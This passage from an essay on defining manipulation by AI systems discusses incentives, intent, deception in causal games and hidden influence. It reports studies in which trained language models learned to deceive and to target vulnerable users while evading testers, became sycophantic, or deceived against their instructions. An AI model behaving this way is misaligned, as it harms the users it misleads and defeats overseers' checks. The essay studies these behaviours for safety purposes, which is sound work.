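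Farquhar and colleagues are not defining manipulation, and they leave it to the developer to decide what is delicate. A developer need not put fractions on the list, since right answers are easy to reward. But the result then depends mostly on the developer's decision. It is also easy to say that a customer should believe the truth about the stock, and much harder to say which coats she should like. A store that took the method seriously might let its assistant influence her beliefs about the stock but protect her taste in coats. That seems sensible, but the store would have to make that judgment itself.

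The method can also miss cases. A system with no incentive to change someone's politics may still change them while pursuing something else, and instrumental control incentives do not cover such side effects. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third requirement, that the delicate state should be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. This argument is weaker for someone who gets most of their political information from one chatbot. Proving that a state is stable remains an open problem, though a single bad example can show that it is unstable.

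### Whether systems act on their incentives

An incentive is not sufficient for manipulation. The tutor has one and teaches honestly. A sales bot might have one and never exploit it because its training was too short or its data too limited. Training might also have produced an honest pitch that worked fairly well, without ever reaching the dishonest one that would have worked better.

An incentive is not necessary for manipulation either. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme example of an untrained system with random settings, which could in principle manipulate someone very effectively, though this is extremely unlikely. More realistically, a system might manipulate people through imitation or because it was instructed to. In the 2026 book-buying experiment, the chatbots steered people toward sponsored books because they were instructed to. We could stretch "incentive" to cover this,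 because training rewards models for following instructions, but then a model would have an incentive for everything it does on request.

Still, Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, and experimental evidence supports this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward. The reward was feedback from simulated users, which stood in for a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

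When only 2% of users are vulnerable, testers can miss the manipulation. Someone who reads 50 conversations chosen at random has a 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users, and the model would then appear to behave well. Williams and Carroll also tried adding safety training and using other models to filter out bad examples. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler. The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to identify the users who reward manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often real people would do so, because the researchers made some of the simulated users vulnerable.

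OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

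El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came close to building the sales bot. They trained language models to compete at winning over simulated audiences, with instructions to stay truthful. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and in simulated elections a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. So a reward for persuading people can lead a system to deceive against its instructions, at least with simulated audiences. The same reward could also favour an honest argument, which leads to a harder set of cases.

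### Good arguments with something behind them

Gorin uses three stories to argue that people can manipulate others with nothing but good reasons.

In Lucrative Suicide, James is the heir and Jacques is his devout cousin. Jacques has concluded after long reflection that without God he would have no reason to go on living. James presents him with the strongest arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself.

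In Trust Me, a man spends two months giving you sound advice so that you will trust him when he later lies to you, but he has to leave the country for good before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating you all along, and that you could reasonably say so if you found his journal a year later.

In Global Warming, Candidate Green is running for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and she knows she would lose if she said so. She asks polling experts which issues voters care about most, adopts the popular position on everything except emissions, argues for those positions persuasively, and wins. Then she aggressively pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that we can suppose the popular policies were also the right ones, so that people who voted for her platform had good reason to.

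Gorin takes his diagnosis from a remark by Claudia Mills, who wrote that manipulators are interested in reasons as "causal levers" and that a bad reason may work as well as a good one. Gorin points out that someone who cares only about what works will also use good reasons whenever they work best.

A defender of the view that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason can respond to each story, most easily to Lucrative Suicide. That story counts as subversion on the wide reading, because Jacques was presumably wrong to think that life without God is not worth living, and James relied on that mistake. James's arguments may all have been sound, but Jacques took the last step himself, and that step was unsound. A sales bot does something similar if it truthfully describes a coat's down filling to a customer who wrongly believes that down is waterproof.

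In the other two stories, the defender can point to false beliefs about the persuader. You believe your adviser is honest, and you are wrong even though you have good evidence. Green's voters think they know what she will do in office, but they are wrong about her plans on the subject she cares about most. If they would have voted differently had they known, her good arguments for the rest of the platform don't settle whether they had good reason to vote for her.

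In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk considers a reply along these lines and rejects it. Klenk's example is a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and gets elected. The voters may have gone wrong by acting on a disingenuous influence. Klenk objects that this would make manipulation a matter of getting someone to break a rule against being manipulated, which is nearly circular. The defender can probably avoid the circularity, because "she cares about the environment" is an ordinary false belief, and we can see that it is false without a theory of manipulation.

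Suppose, though, that the voters never thought about her motives and that she keeps every promise. The defender must then say that she manipulated nobody. I find this easier to accept than it sounds. Everyone in a courtroom knows that a barrister would argue for the other side if it had hired her, and few people would call it manipulation when she gives the jury a sound argument. If James had begun by saying, "I stand to inherit, and here is why I think there is no God," he would still be monstrous, but it would be much less clear that he was manipulative. If openness about the motive changes our judgment that much, Gorin's stories may depend more on concealment than on the use of good reasons.

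Trust Me is still a problem for anyone trying to detect manipulation by reading messages. A shopping assistant that earns reward over a year might give accurate advice for eleven months because a trusted assistant can sell more with one false deadline in December. A reviewer who reads the first eleven months of messages will find only good advice. A causal influence diagram could show how the advice builds the customer's trust and so leads to later sales, but the diagram would be the same for an honest assistant that aims for repeat business.

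### Indifference to reasons

Gorin later proposed a different definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes his 2018 suggestion that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", whether or not it bypasses or subverts anybody's rationality. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), develops a similar idea under the name of careless influence. A persuader manipulates if they

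- aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method; and
- disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The second condition concerns how the persuader chose the method. As Klenk explains it, a manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed the target's reasons to them. Klenk compares this to Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether what they say is true. A persuader who doesn't care about revealing reasons can still give a good argument, just as a bullshitter can say something true.

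This definition handles several cases that were problems for other definitions. A picture or a display of emotion can reveal a reason without stating an argument, by helping someone recognise the reason and respond to it. So a designer who puts a diseased lung on a cigarette packet because the statistics fail to convey the danger is not careless, but one who would have used any picture that cut sales is careless. Teenagers who nag their parents for a phone count as manipulative because they have stopped caring whether their parents can see a reason to buy it.

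The idea also fits systems that choose among messages. Suppose a sales bot has two arguments for a coat, a sound one that persuades 60% of customers in tests and an unsound one that persuades 70%. If the bot maximises purchases, it will use the unsound argument. If the figures were reversed, it would use the sound one, and a reviewer would see a bot that gives customers good reasons. On Klenk's account, the bot manipulates customers in both cases, because it chooses its argument in the same way.

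A developer might try to discourage unsound arguments by deducting from the bot's reward when it uses one. If one percentage point of persuasion is worth one point of reward, the bot chooses as follows.

| Deduction for an unsound argument | Sound 60%, unsound 70% | Sound 70%, unsound 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unsound (70 against 60) | Sound (70 against 60) |
| 5 points | Unsound (65 against 60) | Sound (70 against 55) |
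| 15 points | Sound (60 against 55) | Sound (70 against 45) |

In the last column all three bots behave alike because the sound argument is also the most persuasive. A tester can detect carelessness only in situations where an unsound argument would persuade more customers. The table also suggests that concern for reasons comes in degrees, since the bot with the 15-point deduction would switch to the unsound argument if that persuaded 80% of customers. Klenk treats manipulation as all or nothing and allows only its wrongness to vary. A developer would probably find it more useful to know how much more persuasive an unsound argument must be before a system chooses it over a sound one than to know only whether the system is manipulative.

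Such a test is hard to run because someone has to judge which arguments are sound, and the system has to be able to predict the persuasion rates. If it can't, its choices will be little evidence of what it is willing to trade. Klenk suggests using causal modelling to assess whether a persuader would have chosen differently.

### Where indifference gives the wrong answer

The obvious objection is that this account counts far too much influence as manipulation, because so much influence is careless. Most sellers would drop a good reason for a catchy tune if the tune sold more. The barrister also counts as a manipulator if she would use any argument the rules allow. So does a cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level out of concern for diners' health, because moving the salad does not show diners why they should eat it. Klenk accepts that many economic interactions will count as manipulative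 and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. On this account, parents manipulate small children all the time, often permissibly.

That reply may be fine for a philosophical theory, but it leaves a safety team with a very long list that includes even the maths tutor. Suppose the tutor can either explain why fractions need a common denominator or teach a memory trick that gives the right answer without any understanding, and the trick raises quiz scores more. A tutor that maximises scores will teach the trick. Its pupils will believe true things about fractions, and most parents would call this poor teaching rather than manipulation.

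Klenk suggests that there may be an obstacle in principle to machines influencing people without manipulating them. He argues that most artificial systems cannot grasp causes, let alone what makes something a reason for something else, so they cannot aim to reveal reasons. This part of the argument is now weak, because language models can explain, criticise and repair arguments in detail. But the ability to recognise a good reason does not make a system choose a message because of it. The bot in the first row of the table might be able to identify which of its arguments is sound and still choose between them on other grounds.

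The careless-influence account also seems to miss some cases of manipulation. To show that manipulation need not be hidden, Klenk borrows a story from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk counts this as manipulation, but it may not qualify under the careless-influence account. Mike sincerely thinks that his fear is a reason for Janice to stay at home and that guilt is the right response, and he may have chosen his words to make her see this. If so, he cares a great deal about revealing what he takes to be her reasons.

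The version in *Interpersonal Manipulation* has a further difficulty. There Klenk says that a persuader avoids manipulation only if they would have chosen a different method had this one not revealed reasons, and the method they chose does reveal them. A teacher who sincerely tries to explain a proof, but picks an explanation so muddled that it reveals nothing, meets the first condition and fails the second. She would count as a manipulator, although she only explained the proof badly. The 2022 version does not count her as one, because she did not disregard whether her explanation would help.

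Two of Klenk's other judgments show how much depends on the counterfactual. Klenk says a marketer who puts up an accurate poster about a new medicine is not manipulating passers-by, even if the marketer doesn't care about their ultimate goals. That seems right, but on Klenk's account it holds only if the marketer would have refused a misleading poster that sold more. To judge a meditation app's reminders, we have to ask whether the designers would have chosen them if they gave users no reason to meditate. We can't answer either question by looking at the poster or the reminder. For a company, the answer might be in its internal emails, and for a trained system, in the reward and in how the system behaves when the most effective message is not a sound one.

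### How persuasive systems use facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Personalising the message and using a larger model increased persuasiveness less than many people had feared. Extra training for persuasion raised it by as much as 51%, and the choice of instructions by as much as 27%. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, which looks like rational persuasion. But where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

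One of the training methods resembles the sales bot with no deduction. A second model scored several possible replies by how persuasive it predicted they would be, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. Accuracy had no weight in that choice, so the procedure was careless in Klenk's sense, even when the selected reply was true.

Persuasive arguments can also be accurate. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to change their minds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and none false. The evidence mostly supported the model's position, so good arguments were easy to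 find. A model assigned a side on a contested political question may have fewer good arguments available.

The political experiment doesn't establish that the false claims persuaded people. A model pushed to supply as many facts as possible may run out of true ones and start making false claims. In that case, people might have found accurate claims just as convincing, and greater persuasiveness was not why the systems made false ones. A definition that requires a preference for bad arguments would then exclude these systems. Klenk's would still cover them, because a system that moves from true claims to false ones without changing its behaviour has shown indifference to whether its claims are true.

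## Intent in systems that may have no mental states

A very tall person may intimidate others without trying to. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives this as an example of unintentional influence. Such a person may get their way more often than shorter colleagues, but few of us would say they manipulate anybody. Many philosophers make intention part of the definition of manipulation to exclude such cases.

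Accounts of manipulation differ on whether the manipulator has to intend the outcome (a customer buys a coat), the influence (she comes to believe she must hurry), or the damage to her reasoning. Noggle's 1996 account requires something like the last, since his manipulator aims at a response that the manipulator himself thinks is faulty. Cohen's *Manipulation and Deception* (2017) requires only that the manipulator intentionally influence someone in a predictable direction, by means that compromise good judgment. The manipulator seems to need to intend the influence but not the harm to judgment. In one of Cohen's examples, Paul manipulates Mary into liking him and gives her some false beliefs. He didn't intend those beliefs, so he hasn't deceived her, but he has still manipulated her.

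Marcia Baron's condition is weaker still. As Carroll and colleagues report it, manipulators need only have an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. They need not be aware of any intent to manipulate. A mother who wants her son to come to lunch and says whatever will get him there would qualify, even if she has never thought of what she is doing as manipulation.

Recklessness resembles the indifference to reasons that Klenk describes, but legal recklessness also requires some knowledge of the risk. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes the American Model Penal Code, under which a reckless person "consciously disregards" a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Ashton adds that small risks add up in automated systems. If a shopping assistant has a 0.5% chance of misleading each customer, the chance that it misleads at least one of a thousand customers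 is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

### Intention as a counterfactual

Formal definitions of intent depend on what an agent would otherwise have done, rather than on what it had in mind. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines these concepts for an agent that has a utility function and assigns probabilities to different ways the world might work.

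- The agent intends an action if it performed the action, had an alternative, and expected at least as much utility from this action as from any other.
- It intends to affect certain variables if, once those variables were guaranteed the values that the action would give them, some alternative would be at least as good. The set of variables must be the smallest for which this holds, or part of that set.
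- It intends to bring about a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, thinks the value possible, and expects no other possible value to be better.

The second definition matters most. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a restaurant table to kill his cousin Rufus for an inheritance, and Rufus is having lunch there with Sibella. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if only Sibella's death were guaranteed. Louis therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies, and Sibella's death is a side effect.

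What a person intends by an action depends on which alternatives we compare it with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both results, but if the alternative is a job with the same pay that wouldn't impress her, he intends only to impress her.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in the third definition. In their example, a recommender earns reward for watch time, and its user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The recommender does best when the user is asleep, though it cannot make anyone sleepy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the recommender intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues fix this by applying the guarantee to particular outcomes in particular situations, so that an agent can intend only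 what it believes it can affect.

Their recommender also shows that intention alone doesn't distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence. It can keep the user watching with a film that suits her taste or with an addictive one. Both earn the same reward, and under either policy it intends her to watch. Ward and colleagues prove that intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical test, which is whether a path runs from the decision through the outcome to the utility. So a maths tutor intends to change its pupils' beliefs in the same sense that a sales bot intends to change its customers'.

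The theorem also affects what a definition of manipulation should require the manipulator to intend. The false warning leads to the purchase through the customer's belief about stock, so the bot can intend that belief. But the purchase doesn't depend on whether the belief is false or whether hurrying is bad reasoning, so a definition that required the bot to intend the falsehood or the bypassing of reason would miss nearly every sales bot.

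### Ashton's conditions from criminal law

Ashton draws on criminal law because courts will probably have to judge algorithms before legislators have written rules for them. In Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees by its own estimate that its action can cause it, and aims at it. The aim can be explicit or implicit. An implicit aim requires only that some other available action was less likely to cause the result.

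A person can intend an unlikely result. An assassin who fires from very far away and happens to hit still intended to kill. A person also intends the necessary means to their goal. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor because he wanted to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

Ashton also defines oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, even if the bomb is unreliable, because they will almost certainly die if it works. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition doesn't count those deaths as intended, and Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), extends it to cover them. Oblique intent would matter for manipulation if a bot sold insurance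 by frightening people and could predict that they would lose sleep as a side effect.

The implicit aim clause looks too broad. Read literally, it implies that an honest assistant that recommends a good coat intends to make the customer poorer, because it foresees that she will have less money afterwards and could have kept quiet. Ashton defends the clause as a reflection of what courts do when they cannot observe the accused's thoughts, but a court would presumably also consider that the customer got a good coat for her money.

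### Deception in a structural causal game

A structural causal game extends the causal influence diagram to several agents, each with its own decisions and utility. Ward and other co-authors used such games to define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. A signaller deceives a target about a claim if

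- the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision;
- the target believes the claim, and it is false; and
- the signaller does not believe the claim.

On this behavioural definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false.

In their example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The army knows whether it is strong, but its enemy does not. The army either defends or retreats, and the enemy sees this choice and then decides whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points if it is not attacked, plus 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

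Suppose the enemy attacks only armies that retreat. The army's options then look like this.

| Army's policy | If strong | If weak | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Retreat when weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Retreat when weak, with no attack guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The army does best by always defending. The enemy's policy is sensible too, since 90% of the armies it sees defending are strong.

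Now take a weak army that defends. If it had a guarantee against attack, it would switch to the honest policy and score 3.0, so it intends the enemy to hold back. The enemy behaves as if it had seen a strong army, and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one, so it falsely believes that the army is strong. The army does not believe this, because it would defend whatever it observed about itself. All three conditions hold, and the army deceives the enemy. (By the same test the army doesn't believe that it is weak either, which is an odd thing to conclude about an army that has just looked.)

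The third condition solves a problem that Kenton and colleagues' definition had with honest mistakes. A shopping assistant that relies on an out-of-date database gives a low-stock warning only because the database shows low stock, so it believes the warning and deceives nobody. An assistant that shows everyone the same warning, whatever the stock, does not believe it.

Sahbane and colleagues also used the definition during training, with a check that rejects any policy it finds deceptive. They compared this with removing any incentive for the signaller to influence the target. Both methods produced honest armies. In a second game, where the signaller could score only by influencing the target's decision, the agent with the check learned to report honestly, while the agent without the incentive learned nothing, much like the maths tutor that gets no credit for changing beliefs. The games were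 tiny, though, and the check went through every possible situation, which would be hard to do when training a chatbot.

Deception is too narrow a definition of manipulation. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes a mother who objects to her daughter's trivial choice by bringing up the hardship of raising her. This works even though the daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing and nobody needs to believe anything false.

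### Testing for intent from outside

These definitions rely on the agent's own beliefs and utilities, which are hard to find in a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test, in which the tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that this test agrees with their original definition if the system always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains by doing so.

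One test for intent used GPT-4, a leading model at the time. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This suggests that the first answer was meant to get the user to seek help.

In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this result implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming C-4 may have alerted the model to what it was translating, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. The same problem would arise if a tester told a sales bot that the customer had already ordered, because the added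 sentence might affect the bot's behavior in ways other than by guaranteeing the order.

### An accident, an imitation and a retraining loop

Carroll and colleagues show why a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent may be too broad. In a case like theirs, a new sales bot tries messages at random to find out what sells, and one of them is a false deadline. Even a definition that requires covertness, harm and an incentive would count that message as manipulation, although the bot sent it more or less by accident.

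Ashton agrees that a random explorer hardly intends the results of its actions. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions, a bot that expects the same from every message intends whichever one it sends, because they all tie for best. But it doesn't intend the sale, because the other messages were already just as good without a guaranteed sale. That answer seems correct, and the case is rightly excluded as manipulation by the bot. The store, however, may have been reckless to let the bot experiment on real customers. The exclusion also ends quickly, because once the bot has learned that false deadlines sell and sends them for that reason, it intends the sales.

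The companion chatbot that picked up guilt-tripping from novels is a harder case. If it produces whatever text its training made likely, it will keep pleading after the user has agreed to stay up and talk, so under the behavioural test it doesn't intend to keep her there. Under Ashton's conditions it might, provided that it can predict the effect of its words, because it could have said something less likely to keep her up. The counterfactual definitions miss this case, even though the nightly guilt trips work on the user as they would if a person had planned them.

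Imitating people may also involve planning. Carroll and colleagues cite some evidence, which other researchers dispute, that language models represent the hidden states of the people who wrote their training text. A model that imitates a schemer well enough would change tactics when the schemer would, so the behavioural test would detect an intention. The test is therefore most likely to find no intention in a chatbot that imitates schemers poorly.

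The third case is a recommender that only predicts the next click. Its owner retrains it every week and keeps the settings that make the most money. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this process could push the system towards strategies that change users over the long term, even though each version optimises only a short-term measure. No version plans to make anyone angrier or more predictable. The gains from changing users' tastes come only in later weeks, so no single version is trained to increase them. Any definition applied to one version at a time therefore misses the case.

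We could instead apply the test to the whole loop, by considering whether a year of retraining would have produced a different feed if users' tastes could not be shifted. If so, the loop adapts to its influence on people much as an agent does. Ashton is open to intent in things that are not single minds, such as companies, which can commit crimes, and bee colonies choosing a new home. The test is hard to run, because nobody has a population of users with fixed tastes, and a simulation would be only as good as its model of how tastes change.

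### Whether to leave intent out

Kenton and colleagues' definition does not require intent, and neither does one by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, which depends on what people would endorse if they had full information. Whether a language model has intentions is disputed, but a customer who hurries because of a false deadline spends the same money whether or not the model has them.

Carroll and colleagues note that the law requires market manipulation to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Some offences are hard to describe without referring to intent. Ashton's example is spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them and so mislead the market about supply or demand. An algorithm would not be spoofing if it can't have intentions, even if it cancels many orders.

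Looking to the programmer for intent works only for some systems. In a 2020 ruling on cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market rate, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's when writing the software, because the software was deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output. This approach helps much less when a system has learned its behaviour from data and the programmer never anticipated that behaviour.

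The main objection to dropping intent from the definition is that accidents then count as manipulation. Klenk (2024) also criticises Kenton and colleagues' definition as so broad that it could burden designers with too many requirements. Counting only repeated behaviour would exclude a system that explores at random, but not an assistant that gives the same false warning every night because of a database error. That warning differs from a lie because the assistant would drop it if the database were corrected. A tester can check this without deciding whether the assistant has a mind, so this part of intent may be worth keeping even in a definition that avoids the word.

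### Manipulated by nobody

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, separates manipulating from being manipulated. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful. Klenk asks us to suppose that Iago was a cyborg. Whatever is wrong with Othello's belief seems to be the same in both cases, so we should be able to describe it without first settling what Iago is. The belief need not be false, since Othello could still complain about how he came to hold it even if Desdemona had been unfaithful.

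Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. Iago violated Othello's entitlement to the truth by deceiving him about Desdemona's fidelity. If Othello had got the same false belief from a bad dream, the result would still have been tragic, but he would not have been manipulated. Technology can cause or enable injustices whether or not it is an agent, so people can be manipulated as a result of technology even if the technology itself never manipulates anyone.

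This account can cover the chatbot that imitates novels and the retrained recommender, provided that what they do to people is unjust. Much then depends on what "the relevant sense" means. Klenk mentions the story of underpasses deliberately built low, which kept certain classes of people from reaching places of recreation. An injustice explains why those people stayed away, but most of us would say they were shut out, not manipulated. Accidents are again difficult. To decide whether a customer misled about stock by an out-of-date database was manipulated, we would need to know whether an honest mistake can be an injustice.

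## Hidden influence

Iago's scheme works only while Othello fails to see what Iago is doing, and the shopping assistant's false deadline stops working once the customer knows it is false. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "hidden influence". In their full definition, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. The influence is covert if the target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision.

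Defining manipulation as hidden influence clearly separates it from persuasion and coercion. People usually know when someone is giving them reasons or threatening them, so they can take that into account. A customer who doesn't know that a salesman earns commission can't discount his enthusiasm for that reason, and she may feel manipulated when she finds out.

On other versions of the view, the influence can be visible as long as the intention behind it is hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Radim Belohrad, who holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield, who holds that they use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. These versions fit some of Gorin's stories better. Jacques, for example, knew that James was arguing with him about God, but presumably didn't know that James wanted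 the inheritance.

### What the target has to be unaware of

Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not know about a system's training, how it makes decisions, or even that it is operating, and that it is unclear which of these matters. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques that covers cases where the person is likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how the influence works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. Belohrad and Whitfield would add unawareness of the persuader's aim.

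The answer can determine whether a single message counts as manipulation. Suppose the shopping assistant truthfully tells an undecided customer, "Most of our customers in rainy cities buy this coat." The store makes more money on this coat than on the others and has told the assistant to promote it. The assistant chose that sentence because the customer's past purchases suggest that she likes to buy what other people buy.

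| What has to be hidden | What the customer knows | Is the influence hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| That a system is trying to influence her | She knows she is talking to the store's AI assistant | No |
| Its aim | She knows it wants a sale, but not that it favours this coat | Depends how exactly we describe the aim |
| Its method | She doesn't know why it chose that sentence | Yes |
| Its effect | She thinks she bought the coat for its hood | Yes |

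The last row is the least useful because people are often wrong about what influenced them, even when it was a good argument. A definition that required only that people be unaware of the effect would count much rational persuasion as hidden.

Susser and colleagues' second condition, that the customer couldn't easily find out the chatbot's aim, helps a little, because she can ask the chatbot why it recommended the coat. Whether or not she asks, its aim is arguably not hidden if it would tell her about the store's instructions, but is hidden if it would deny having any.

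### Measuring how much an influence depends on concealment

Alan Strudler, whom the Stanford entry also quotes, suggests a sufficient condition for manipulation. A chain of events changes someone's behaviour and does so "only because the person is unaware of that chain". This asks for more than concealment, since a hidden influence might work equally well in the open. It is also easier to test. An experimenter can tell some people about the influence, leave others uninformed, and calculate

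disclosure effect = effect without disclosure − effect with disclosure.

If Strudler's condition holds, the influence has no effect once people know about it, so the disclosure effect is as large as the original effect. If concealment makes no difference, the disclosure effect is zero. Each row of the table would have its own figure, because learning the store's profit margin might change the customer's mind even if learning that she is talking to an AI would not.

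Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found a large difference between people who were warned about a chatbot's possible manipulation and people who were not. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had instructions to steer them towards a harmful aim, such as taking big financial risks, without revealing that it had an agenda. About half the participants saw an ordinary chat window. The others saw a warning after the chatbot's third reply that it could be manipulative, and labels under any reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. They could click on a reply to see the tactic, how it might be working on them and what hidden aim it might serve.

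On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' belief in the claim that the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points without the disclosures and by 3.3 points with them, so the disclosures reduced the increase by 12.0 points, or 78%. The true percentage could be higher because the researchers offered people topics on which their initial belief and confidence were low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little when people answer again, whatever happens in between. That would inflate both increases without changing the 12-point difference.

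A more serious difficulty is that people who are told a chatbot may be manipulative could start to distrust good advice too. To check, researchers would need to attach a similar notice to an honest chatbot. If its advice moved beliefs by 15 points without the notice and 9 with it, general distrust could account for half of the 12 points. The experiment had no such group. It also disclosed the attempt, the method and the aim together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

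The labels also relied on information that an outside tester would not have. The chatbot planned each reply by choosing a tactic and an incentive, and the interface displayed the plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactic and incentive from the text of 100 replies, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier's answers hardly matched theirs. So a tester who wants to measure the effect of disclosing a method may first have to get it from the system.

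Disclosing only that an AI is involved seems to do much less. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support was 0.11 points higher among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw none, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points lower to 1.96 higher. Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

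These messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, and the researchers had corrected their factual errors, so it is perhaps unsurprising that their effect didn't depend on who people thought wrote them. Other results are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. In another, disclosing AI authorship made little difference to the effect of messages tailored to the reader's personality. But Gallegos and colleagues measured how far arguments changed people's views, which can differ from how persuasive people say the arguments are.

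The evidence on nudges also goes against Strudler's condition. In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that the mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark". Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants, that compared hidden nudges with disclosed ones. The disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more, by 0.12 standard deviations. That advantage may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias reduce it to about zero, although a third increases it, and some of the disclosures asked people to help the researchers. But the results don't support the idea that disclosure weakens nudges.

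About 88% of the effects that Bruns and colleagues collected came from one kind of nudge, defaults, which are the options people get if they do nothing. Only two of the studies took place in the field.

Suppose the shopping assistant adds a warranty to every order unless the customer removes it, and customers keep it just as often when a note explains why it is there. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, the store could be manipulating its customers without the note but not with it, even though it sells the same number of warranties either way. This makes sense if manipulation is wrong because it hides the influence from people. But someone who objects to the warranty because it exploits customers' inertia will think the note changes very little.

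### Influence in plain sight

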